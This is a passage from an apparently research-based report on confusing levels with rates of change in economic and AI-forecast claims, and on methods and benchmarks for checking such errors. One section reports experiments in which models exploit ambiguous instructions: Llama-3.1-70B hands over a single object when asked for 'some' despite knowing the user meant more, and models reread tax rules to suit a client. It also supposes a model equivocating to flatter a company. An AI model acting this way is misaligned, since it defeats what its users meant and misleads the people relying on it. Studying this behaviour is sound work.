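Anthropic's growth slowed both in percentage terms and in dollars. After a quarter of 144% growth, the next quarter's dollar gain is smaller if growth drops below 59%, and Anthropic's gain did shrink, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. But OpenAI gained only $3.3 billion that quarter, so it fell further behind Anthropic. To tell whether the gap is closing when Anthropic is slowing and OpenAI is speeding up, a reader needs both companies' revenues as well as their growth rates.

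Anthropic's revenue figures include sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so the size of the gap between the two companies is uncertain. The widening of the gap is more certain, because it would disappear only if counting Anthropic's sales in OpenAI's way removed about 40% of them in both quarters.

### Data centres and US output

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the boom in data centres had made GDP about 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 than it would otherwise have been. This is a claim of order 0, because it compares two levels of GDP at the same date. Someone could misread it as 0.3 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would be a claim of order 1.

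The boom began in mid-2024, so the gain took a little over two years, which works out to about 0.13 points of extra growth a year. Furman also simulated what might happen next. The last row of the table shows the misreading for comparison.

| Assumption | Effect on the level of GDP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Data centre spending stays at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% |
| Spending keeps rising, by half a percent of GDP a year | +0.7% |
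| GDP growth is 0.3 points higher every year from mid-2024 | +1.4% |

In the first row, spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth after 2026. Steady spending contributes about the same amount to GDP each year, so only an increase in spending adds to growth. Even an increase has a small effect, because Furman assumes that 75% of the extra investment is imported, and imports don't count towards US output.

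A gain in the level of GDP still adds to output every year it lasts. Furman's figures for data centre spending imply a GDP of about $34 trillion, so a gain of 0.3% is worth roughly $100 billion a year.

The same distinction applies to a bust. The boom and the accompanying rise in share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6%. In Furman's simulation, losing both would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. Growth would then return to normal, which an optimist might call a recovery, but GDP would still be lower than if the boom had continued, because normal growth from a lower level doesn't make up the loss. Furman also blurs the distinction a little, writing that a fall in share prices could take away "much of that growth", where "growth" means the 0.6% gain in the level of GDP.

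A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in computing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both figures can be true. If an economy grows from 100 to 101 while its technology investment grows from 3.12 to 4.04, that investment is 4% of the new total and 92% of the increase.

Concluding from the 92% that the economy would hardly have grown without AI requires assuming that nothing else would have changed, which Furman rejected. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss. The 92% also counts investment before subtracting imported equipment, so it doesn't conflict with the later estimate of 0.3%.

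A wrong unit can lead to the same misreading. Panday and Gruenwald, writing for S&P Global, estimated that by the second quarter of 2025, investment in data centres and related technology had made US GDP "about 0.5 percentage point larger" than if such spending had kept to its earlier trend. They are comparing levels of GDP, so the unit should be percent, because half a percentage point sounds like an addition to the growth rate.

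### US productivity

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This growth rate was at the low end of its range for the past two years. A commentator could truthfully call productivity growth weak without giving the rate, and a reader could wrongly conclude that workers had become less productive. Output per hour had risen, because the growth rate was above zero.

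Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a much stronger figure for the same quarter, but explains below the headline that 3.6% is an annualised rate. Output per hour rose by 0.9% in those three months.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised the figures. The table compares the first estimates with those in its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

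| Third quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the quarter, at an annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Growth in the quarter, not annualised | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Growth over the year | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The revision raised the level of output per hour by only about 0.3%, but it may have reversed the claim about the change in the rate. Growth over the year to the second quarter was 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). Yearly growth first appeared to have slowed from that figure to 2.1%, but the revised estimate showed a rise to 2.4%. The 2.2% was also a first estimate, so even the new direction isn't certain. A claim about a change in the rate is generally easier to overturn than a claim about the level, because it depends on small differences between uncertain growth rates.

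Whether productivity growth is weak also depends on the comparison. It has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. The first estimate of 2.1% can seem disappointing compared with the past two years but good compared with the past twenty. *Q1 2026*, a May 2026 commentary on US productivity, put the trend at 2.5% and called it a revival. Two months later, the economist Ilian Mihov told a Chinese newspaper that productivity growth had slowed in 2026. Both claims can be true, because growth can be slower than last year and still faster than in the previous decade.

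冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, reports that Mihov went on to say that the same equipment and the same workers were producing less. He based this on his recalculation of total factor productivity, which measures output after allowing for both labour and capital. He found that its growth was negative. Without that finding, the remark would have been a jump from slower growth to a fall in the level. Suppose output per hour rises by 2%, but new equipment alone should have raised it by 2.5%. Output per hour has gone up, but the same workers with the same equipment would have produced about 0.5% less.

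In the same article, Furman estimates that AI may have added a cumulative total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth since 2019. Over six and a half years, that is less than 0.1 points a year. A reader who missed the word "cumulative" would take 0.5 points as the annual effect and overstate it more than sixfold.

Sometimes the wording of a report confuses growth with acceleration, but the figures make the meaning clear. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, about the same quarter of 2025, reports that productivity "accelerated at a 4.9 percent annualized rate". Read strictly, this means the growth rate itself was rising by 4.9% a year. Few readers would take it that way, because the next sentence gives growth of 4.1% for the quarter before. Productivity grew at a 4.9% rate, and its growth rate rose by 0.8 percentage points.

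### "Slow takeoff" and the date of powerful AI

People who forecast AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far more powerful. For years, many of them have used "slow takeoff" to mean one without sudden jumps. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to this usage in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*.

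Raemon had long mistakenly assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Raemon credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. Christiano expected progress to be smooth and powerful AI to arrive relatively late, so someone who learned the term from his forecasts would have had little reason to separate the two ideas.

Smooth progress could well bring powerful AI sooner. Progress speeds up early if people use each generation of AI to build the next, but if they wait until near the end to do this, progress is slower for years and then jumps. The table uses an invented measure of AI ability, on which takeoff is the rise from 100 to 1,000. Ability doubles every year on the smooth path, while on the sharp path it grows by 26% a year for ten years and then rises tenfold in one year.

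| Year | Smooth path | Sharp path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 50 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 100 |
| 11 | 20,480 | 1,000 |

The smooth takeoff can fairly be called "slow" because it lasts more than three years, while the sharp one lasts a single year. But the smooth path reaches 1,000 before year 7, and the sharp path doesn't get there until year 11. A policymaker who heard that experts expected a slow takeoff might decide there was plenty of time to prepare, when the slow path actually leaves less time than the sharp one.

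The date when AI reaches 1,000 is about the level, the length of the takeoff is about the rate of change, and smoothness is about how abruptly that rate changes. To conclude that a smooth takeoff will also be late, a forecaster needs the starting level and the growth rate in the years before takeoff.

Raemon believes that the term wasted a great deal of time in arguments on LessWrong and will mislead policymakers. Raemon supports the first claim with personal experience, not a count of misunderstandings, and the second is a prediction. One reader's comment illustrates the problem. The reader agreed that the term was confusing but thought of "fast" as the slope of the curve, so even Raemon's title seemed to them to use the word in a different sense.

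Raemon suggests calling a takeoff "smooth" or "sharp", or "soft" or "hard". The commenter suggests describing a takeoff as rapid or gradual and its onset as soon or late. The commenter's wording is clumsier, but it makes forecasters state the date and the speed separately.

### AI's pace and its level

Arguments about AI progress often include claims about both how good AI is and how fast it is improving. It is hard to find a clear exchange from 2026 in which one side argues from the pace and the other from the level, but the reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November, comes fairly close.

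Forlini reports that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model but praised its ability to operate a computer as "nuts". According to 虎嗅网, the investor Matt Shumer found it almost unusable for truly complex tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was very smart but the company had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use and work with. Both sides were describing the model's level at release, one stressing usability and the other intelligence, and they didn't disagree much.

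A reader who concluded that AI progress had slowed would be making the order error. Supporting that conclusion would require scores on the same measure for the new model and at least two earlier ones, along with their release dates. The dates matter because GPT-6 had come out only in September. Suppose one model arrives nine months after its predecessor and scores 9 points higher, and the next arrives two months later and scores 3 points higher. The second launch is disappointing because it brings only a third of the improvement, but the pace of progress has risen from 1 point a month to 1.5.

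Flat sales are even weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's customers may have moved to its rivals' models because those were improving faster.

An older forecast does infer a small final effect from a slowdown in growth. In October 2026, in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics blogger Noah Smith answered Paul Krugman's doubts about AI by quoting what Krugman had written about the internet in 1998. Krugman predicted that "the growth of the Internet will slow drastically" and that by about 2005 its economic impact would prove "no greater than the fax machine's" (as quoted in Smith, 2026). Smith replied that America was "already well into an IT-driven productivity boom" by then.

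A slowdown alone wouldn't support Krugman's conclusion. If a network's yearly growth falls from 80% to 10% over seven years (80, 60, 40, 30, 20, 15 and 10), the network still ends up about eight times as large. Krugman also argued that "most people have nothing to say to each other", so extra connections would be worth little. With that premise, the argument is valid or close to it, but it fails because the premise is false. A checker who looked only for confusion between levels and rates of change would have missed this error.

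Economists at the Federal Reserve avoid this confusion by giving the level and the rate of change in one sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. An enthusiast could quote only the first half of that sentence and a sceptic only the second, and they would appear to contradict each other.

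### Published texts written by AI

Nobody appears to have documented an order error in a published AI-written report or forecast. News coverage of the cases above includes two short texts that their publishers label as AI-generated, and neither contains an order error.

The first case is *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界 on the November productivity figures. It correctly labels the third quarter's 3.6% growth as an annual rate and compares it with 2.1% in the second quarter. It leaves out growth over the full year, which was also 2.1%, so a reader who saw that figure elsewhere could easily mistake it for the second-quarter rate.

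The report adds that the figures may show heavy investment beginning to make businesses more efficient. One quarter of faster growth is weak evidence for this, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The causal claim is weak, but the report does not confuse levels with rates of change.

The second text is the summary at the top of The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It reports the level of revenue, the quarterly growth and the yearly growth separately. It also mentions OpenAI's regained momentum alongside Anthropic's slower growth, which is accurate but could lead readers to conclude, mistakenly, that the gap between them was closing.

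Both texts stay close to the figures they report and draw few conclusions, so they give a model little opportunity to confuse levels with rates of change. A long forecast that argues from growth rates to future totals would be a harder test. Even if the two texts were a random sample, finding no errors in them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with errors in up to 78% of such texts.

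## Checking claims by units, recomputation and consistency

In a long analysis where one figure leads to the next, each step needs checking. Much of this requires no judgement about wording or tone. A checker can write out what each claim measures, compare units, recalculate figures from the data and ask a forecaster the same question in two forms.

### Claims as records

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a model might write for a hospital's managers:

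> The waiting list grew by 600 patients in 2025, after growing by 900 in 2024. The backlog is therefore easing. With fewer patients waiting, the hospital can close its weekend clinic.

Both figures are correct. To check the argument, a person or a program splits it into claims and records each claim's quantity, order, unit, direction, size, period and source. The quantity here is always the number of patients on the list.

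| Claim | Order | Unit | Direction and size | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The list grew by 600 | 1 | Patients per year | Up 600 | 2025 | Hospital data |
| B. It had grown by 900 | 1 | Patients per year | Up 900 | 2024 | Hospital data |
| C. The backlog is easing | 2 | Patients per year per year | Down 300 | 2024 to 2025 | A and B |
| D. Fewer patients are waiting | 1 | Patients per year | Down, size not given | Not given | C |

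When one claim rests on another, the checker compares their orders. Claim C follows from A and B, since the yearly gain fell by 300. The step from C to D goes from order 2 to order 1, so it also requires the starting rate. Claim A gives that rate as a gain of 600 patients in 2025, so the list got longer, which contradicts D. For the list to shrink in 2026, the yearly gain would have to drop by more than 600, over twice as much as it did in 2025. The advice to close the clinic depends on D, so it has no support.

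*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model fill in similar records to check answers about company finances. For each number, the model recorded a word-for-word quote from the evidence, along with the period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis. A program discarded any quote that wasn't in the evidence or didn't contain the number. Fixed rules then accepted the answer, rejected it or abstained. The record has no field for whether a number is a level, a rate of change or a change in that rate, so a change in a growth rate might pass as a growth rate if the other details matched.

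Repeating the arithmetic would catch few of the errors that financial agents make. Guan and colleagues had a model sort 190 wrong answers by their earliest cause, though no person checked the sorting. In 76% of them, the evidence was missing, was wrong or didn't support the answer. In 17%, the agent used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation, which is probably where an order error would belong. Only two answers went wrong because of arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. One agent correctly worked out that a pension expense would change by −$6 million, then reported an increase of $6 million. Recording the direction separately makes this kind of error easy to find.

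### Comparing units

A unit check catches a numerical version of the hospital's mistake. Suppose the list had 12,000 patients at the end of 2025. An analyst who knows that growth fell by 300 subtracts 300 from 12,000 and forecasts a list of 11,700 a year later. But the 12,000 is in patients and the 300 is in patients per year per year, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Multiplying by time converts the units:

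- −300 patients per year per year × 1 year = −300 patients per year
- 600 − 300 = 300 patients per year
- 300 patients per year × 1 year = 300 patients
- 12,000 + 300 = 12,300 patients

If growth slows by the same amount again, the list will therefore have 12,300 patients at the end of 2026.

Checking units often fails for percentages, because dividing patients by patients cancels the unit. The patient list grew by 8.6% in 2024 and 5.3% in 2025, so its growth rate fell by 3.3 percentage points. Writers commonly use a percent sign for levels, rates of change, and changes in those rates.

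| Claim | Order | Unit in full |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is 5% | 0 | Percent of the labour force |
| The list grew by 5.3% | 1 | Percent of the starting list, per year |
| Growth in the list fell by 3.3 points | 2 | Percentage points per year, per year |

A program that compares only percent signs could not distinguish "the list fell by 3.3%" from "growth fell by 3.3 points". One of Guan and colleagues' rules checks percentages, but only for errors of a factor of 100, such as 0.053 where the answer should be 5.3. Recording the full unit would distinguish these claims.

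Writers also leave the time out of a flow's unit. People usually give both a country's emissions this year and its total emissions since 1850 in tonnes, although the first is a flow and the second is a stock. Two different flows can also have the same unit. The rates at which patients join and leave the list are both measured in patients per year, so a unit check won't reveal that a writer has swapped them.

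### Recalculating the claim from the data

Recalculating figures catches many of the errors that checking units misses. A program can use the hospital's last three year-end totals (10,500, 11,400 and 12,000) to calculate every figure that a writer might have meant.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the end of the year | 11,400 | 12,000 |
| Gain | 900 | 600 |
| Growth rate | 8.6% | 5.3% |
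| Change in the gain | | −300 |
| Change in the growth rate | | −3.3 points |

If a report says the list fell by 3.3%, the program finds that number only in the bottom row. The match shows that the claim is wrong and suggests how the writer made the mistake.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a system that recalculates answers about company accounts from the machine-readable figures that US companies file. The system uses a figure only if its period and unit match the question. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a standard definition, never from the answer being checked. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of equations can all be true at once, then compares the recalculated result with the original answer, allowing for rounding. If the system can't establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

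In a test with 600 questions, 92 answers were wrong. The system accepted none of them, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. It abstained on 1.2% of the questions and judged 92.2% of the rest correctly. Since it accepted no wrong answers, its roughly 46 mistakes were all rejections of correct answers.

*SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), describes this result as none of "600 incorrect test claims" being accepted. In the study itself, 600 is the number of questions, not the number of incorrect answers. A checker that only looked for the number in the source would have approved the sentence. Guan and colleagues call such cases "right number, wrong account", a term they take from an earlier benchmark. Order errors often have the same form, as when YouGov's respondents mistook a four-point drop in inflation for a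 4% fall in prices.

Recalculation is most reliable when the checker already has the formula. On the same 600 questions, Guan and colleagues' system made 596 decisions and accepted only one wrong answer. When agents answered more complex financial questions, 76.7% of the answers the system accepted were right, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge.

Claims about trends in politics and the news are harder to check, because the checker first has to find the right data. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) collected 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations, leaving out those that a simple look-up or sum could settle. A model had to choose from 400 yearly data series, pick the relevant countries and dates, and decide whether the data supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or were insufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 63.6% of the time and GPT-5.2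 62.9%, though both models are now old. Always answering "refuted" would have scored about 54%, the share of claims that were false.

The models were particularly weak at choosing data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28 out of 100 on a measure that combines the choice of series with the choice of dates. The available series include both yearly and cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so "emissions are falling" can be true of one and false of the other. Choosing the wrong one is an order error. Strong and Vlachos don't count how many wrong verdicts had this cause.

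The choice of dates can also reverse a verdict. For a claim that Boris Johnson made in 2021 about Britain's emissions and economy, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose data for 1990 to 2019 and found support. The human annotators included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted way to record the period that a claim such as "unemployment is falling" covers, or which release of the data it refers to. A claim record should include both. The release matters because revisions can change a trend, as in December 2026, when a revision to US productivity turned an apparent slowdown into an apparent acceleration.

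Recalculating a number is much more reliable than asking a language model whether it looks right. *NumPert* (2025) tested models on claims with altered numbers and found all of them highly vulnerable to the changes. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a model trained only on unaltered claims got fewer than 13% right when a changed number reversed the correct verdict. Training on altered claims raised this to between 96% and 100%. The same training might help models detect confusion between levels and rates of change if researchers altered claims by replacing "inflation fell" with "prices fell", but there seems to be no published test of this.

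### Asking a forecaster equivalent questions

A checker can't recompute a forecast from data that don't exist yet, but can test whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. If a price index stands at 120, "Will it be above 126 in a year?" and "Will it rise by more than 5% in a year?" describe the same event, because 5% of 120 is 6. A forecaster who answers 40% to the first question and 55% to the second is incoherent, meaning that no set of probabilities could produce both answers.

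A trader who could bet at those odds would make a certain profit. The trader buys a contract for 40 cents that pays €1 if the index is above 126, and sells a contract for 55 cents that pays €1 if the index rises by more than 5%. If the event happens, the trader receives €1 and pays out €1. If not, neither contract pays anything. Either way, the trader keeps 15 cents at the forecaster's expense.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an automatic test. They took forecasting questions from prediction websites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related questions, and put each question to a model separately. They then calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. The table shows four of their ten checks, with the share of cases that OpenAI's o1-mini failed.

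| Check | Requirement | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then A is no likelier than B | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

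A case counted as a failure if it was at least about as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The answers of 40% and 55% about the index would fail, because they would yield more than twice the profit at that threshold.

None of the ten checks links levels to rates. The closest is the paraphrase check, which uses different wordings of a question that normally mean the same thing whatever the facts. The two questions about the index are equivalent only because it starts at 120, so a checker has to state that figure in both. With this addition, the same method could test for confusion between levels and rates. The examples below assume that the index also grew by 4% over the past year.

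| First question | Second question | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will the index be above 126? | Will it rise by more than 5%? | Equal |
| Will it be above 124.8? | Will growth be faster than last year? | Equal |
| Will it be below 120? | Will growth be slower than last year? | The first no higher than the second |

Answers to the last pair of questions can be coherent and still contain an order error. A forecaster who thinks that slower growth means a lower index might answer 40% to both. Asking for the chance that the index ends between 120 and 124.8 would reveal the mistake. Growth is slower than last year if the index ends in that range or below 120, so the chances of those two outcomes must add up to the chance of slower growth. If the forecaster gives the range 35%, the total is 75%, which contradicts the 40% given for slower growth.

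An incoherent pair of answers doesn't prove an order error either. The answers may differ because of the price and return framing that affected the German forecasters, or because the model's answers vary each time it is asked. A checker can measure that variation by repeating each question.

Newer models still give incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges 40% and 38%, but gave the combined range 82%. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On this scale, the answers about the index would score 0.075. All the questions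 were about returns, so the study doesn't test whether models confuse returns with prices.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges at once, its incoherence nearly disappeared. A checker therefore needs to ask related questions in separate conversations, though asking them together is better for getting a coherent forecast. If the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) saw related outcomes together, that might also explain its more favourable finding that most models handled nested and mutually exclusive outcomes correctly.

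Making forecasts coherent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers until they passed a particular check, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did better by training a small model to revise the probabilities using the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions. This reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. Coherence can also improve as a by-product of training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. In a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), this training reduced a model's failures on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

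Yuan and colleagues' method handles sets of outcomes that cover every possibility, opposites, and nested events, such as winning an election by 5% and winning by 1%. Equivalent events are nested in each other, so the method could in principle also check a forecast of a level against the equivalent forecast of a rate. Someone would still have to supply the pairs of questions and the starting level.

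### Turning prose into models

All these checks depend on translating sentences correctly. The closest evidence on how well language models do this comes from system dynamics, where researchers have used them to turn descriptions into diagrams of causes, stocks and flows.

Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 models with the open-source tool sd-ai. The models read sentences such as "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", with nonsense words for X and Y so general knowledge couldn't help. They had to identify each cause, its effect and whether the two move in the same direction. Scores on the 24 tests ranged from 4% for GPT-4o-mini to 100% for o1 and GPT-4.5.

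GPT-4o scored 42%. In all 14 of its failures, the sentence stated that less of one thing leads to less of another, and GPT-4o marked the two as moving in opposite directions. This error matters for claim records because reports on slowdowns contain many sentences about decreases. But the test covers only causal links, so a model could get full marks without being able to distinguish a stock from a flow.

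*LunaSim Copilot*, by Park, Vedula and colleagues, tested the distinction between stocks and flows. Four language models built stock-and-flow models of five systems, four of them from physics, based on short requests that didn't specify which quantities were stocks. The average scores were 67% for GPT-4o, 91% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 95% for o3-mini. The scores also covered file format and layout, so they don't measure understanding of stocks and flows alone.

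The comments on individual errors are more informative. In a model of a trebuchet, a type of catapult, GPT-4o failed to connect the arm's angle (a level), its angular speed (the rate of change) and its angular acceleration (how fast that rate changes). It also didn't recognise when an output should be a stock.

In a third study, *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling* (Botello, Llinas and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o turned three textbook stories into causal diagrams. With detailed instructions and definitions, it reproduced the simplest diagram exactly. On the most complex one, it found only 15% of the expected links. Some mismatches were harmless. In one attempt, GPT-4o wrote "cash availability" where the textbook had "cash shortage", which reversed the direction of several links and lowered the share of matching links to 25%, although the logic was still sound. The same problem arises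 when comparing claim records, because "the shortage fell" and "availability rose" can describe the same fact. A program that compares records has to treat the two quantities as opposites.

The models in these three studies all date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better. None of the studies tested whether a model could identify the order of a claim in a report.

### When a record hides an ambiguity

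Writing a claim record means choosing one meaning for each claim, which can hide the ambiguity that makes an argument fail. In the hospital paragraph, "easing" could mean that the list is growing more slowly or that it is getting shorter.

| Meaning of "easing" | Do the data support it? | Does "fewer patients are waiting" follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The list is growing more slowly | Yes | No |
| The list is getting shorter | No | Yes |

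The argument fails on either meaning of "easing", so a checker who keeps to one meaning will find a fault. But a model that translates one sentence at a time might use the first meaning when comparing "easing" with the data and the second when comparing it with the conclusion, and so approve both steps and miss the equivocation. A model might also accidentally correct the text by recording "fewer patients waiting" as "fewer patients added than last year", which is true.

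Kekatos and colleagues warn that a silent mistranslation produces a "confidently wrong certificate", a valid proof of a different claim. They consider this worse than no proof, because people are less likely to doubt it. They found no study of how often such mistranslations happen in fact-checking. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their program confirms that a quote exists but not that the model recorded the right period or unit. They didn't measure how much such mistakes affect the results.

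Keeping the original words in the record, as Guan and colleagues do, at least lets a person compare the two. A better safeguard is to record every plausible meaning and check each one. The ambiguity matters only if the verdicts differ, and then the writer has to state which meaning they intended. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that a solver could do part of this work. Given the claim that inflation fell by more than three points between two quarters, it would look for a meaning that makes the claim true or prove that there is none. But the conclusion may depend on a different meaning from the one the solver finds. Listing far-fetched meanings would also cause false alarms.

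A checker could find ambiguous sentences by having several models translate the same text independently and looking for claims to which they assign different orders. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a sentence is clear, since models can share a tendency to misread, such as GPT-4o's repeated mistake with sentences about decreases.

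## Fallacy detectors and AI critics

A claim record reveals an equivocation only if the person or model filling it in detects that a word has two meanings. A simpler method is to give a language model the whole text and ask what is wrong with it. Whether this works depends on how often the model detects a real switch of meaning and how often it flags a sound argument as flawed.

### Equivocation in fallacy datasets

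Researchers use collections of faulty arguments, each labelled with its fallacy, to test whether models recognise bad reasoning. LOGIC has 2,449 short examples in 13 classes, taken from educational websites. MAFALDA has only 200 texts but 23 classes. Both include equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within an argument, but neither has a class for confusing a level with its rate of change.

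Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, scored models on the LOGIC and MAFALDA datasets with macro-F1, which scores each class out of 100 and averages the classes equally. A class's score is high only if the model finds most of the examples in that class and rarely applies the label wrongly. GPT-4's best results were 50.5 on LOGIC and 52.9 on MAFALDA, though these are now of historical interest. Because macro-F1 is an average, a model that never recognised equivocation could still score up to 92 on LOGIC by doing perfectly on the other twelve classes.

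A newer study, *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026), reports a separate result for equivocation. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted a few typical patterns for each fallacy from LOGIC's training examples, then o4-mini and five other models matched new arguments to these patterns. GPT-4.1-mini named the right class 65% of the time overall but detected none of the equivocations.

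That result comes from a small model released in 2025 and a test set of 299 arguments, which averages only 23 for each of the 13 classes. But the other models also had more trouble with fallacies that depend on meaning than with those that have a recognisable form. A model can find a circular argument by comparing two sentences, because the argument repeats its conclusion, but an equivocation can look exactly like a valid argument unless the model checks what the repeated word means each time.

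Tests sometimes leave out equivocation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reason from Fallacy*, used GPT-4 to write examples of the fallacies in LOGIC, but excluded equivocation because GPT-4 could hardly understand it. They also cited LOGIC's vague definition of equivocation and the scarcity of real examples. Models that do well on their dataset may therefore be unable to recognise a switch of meaning.

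*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses a format that suits order errors better. Its dataset has 184 arguments in which a false health claim cites a real scientific publication. The model receives the claim, an accurate premise and another relevant fact from the publication. It has to write the false premise that would connect them and name the fallacy.

In one example, the arguer starts from the accurate premise that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus hinders DNA repair and falsely concludes that COVID-19 vaccines do too. The arguer may have failed to distinguish the virus's protein from the vaccine's, which is "Ambiguity", or may have assumed that the two proteins behave alike, which is "False Equivalence". Annotators treated these two classes as interchangeable more often than any other pair.

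Order errors allow the same two diagnoses. "Growth is down, so the firm has fewer customers" may use "growth" in two senses, or it may rest on the unstated, false premise that slower growth means fewer customers. A scorer who accepted only "equivocation" would mark the second diagnosis wrong, although it identifies the problem just as well. Asking for the missing premise avoids this mistake.

People also have trouble identifying such faults. In Glockner and colleagues' study, each annotator found an average of 72.5% of the faulty steps in the final dataset. Their agreement on the class of fallacy was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

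An editor correcting a long report needs to know exactly which passage is faulty, but finding that passage is harder than naming a fallacy. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two models without task-specific training scored between 3.4 and 6.5 out of 100 at locating fallacies, with 20 types to choose from. Both models are now old.

### Using two meanings of one sentence

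A model that does badly at labelling equivocation may still detect that a sentence has two meanings. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested this by giving models goals that the less obvious meaning would serve. In one experiment, a model owned objects such as gold rings and had instructions to keep as many as possible but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some".

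Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. It could therefore identify the intended meaning, but it usually acted on the interpretation that suited its instructions.

Another experiment used tax rules with an ambiguous "and" and "or". Suppose a higher rate applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and the client has donated but is unmarried and lives in New York. The client pays the higher rate if the rule means "(lives in Texas and is married) or has donated", but not if it means "lives in Texas and (is married or has donated)". Choi and colleagues also swapped the two rates, so that the other reading gave the client the lower rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B were among the models most likely to change their reading to suit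 the client.

A writer can equivocate in much the same way with a word like "growth". A model told to present a company favourably might use it for the yearly gain in one paragraph and the growth rate in the next, depending on which looked better. No one seems to have published a test of this, but the tax experiment suggests that a model can notice an ambiguity when it has a reason to look for one, as a debate opponent would.

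A model without such a reason may pick one meaning and not mention the other. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse" and describes its risks in areas such as hiring and law, but doesn't measure how often it happens. Ambiguity collapse in a critic could hide an equivocation, as it could in a claim record.

### LoFa and resistance to bad arguments

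Fallacy labels also don't show whether a bad argument would change a model's mind. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested this with a benchmark called LoFa. It has 1,952 factual questions and about ten arguments for a wrong answer to each, one for every fallacy tested. Each trial has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. If it gets the answer wrong, the trial ends, because there is no correct belief to attack.
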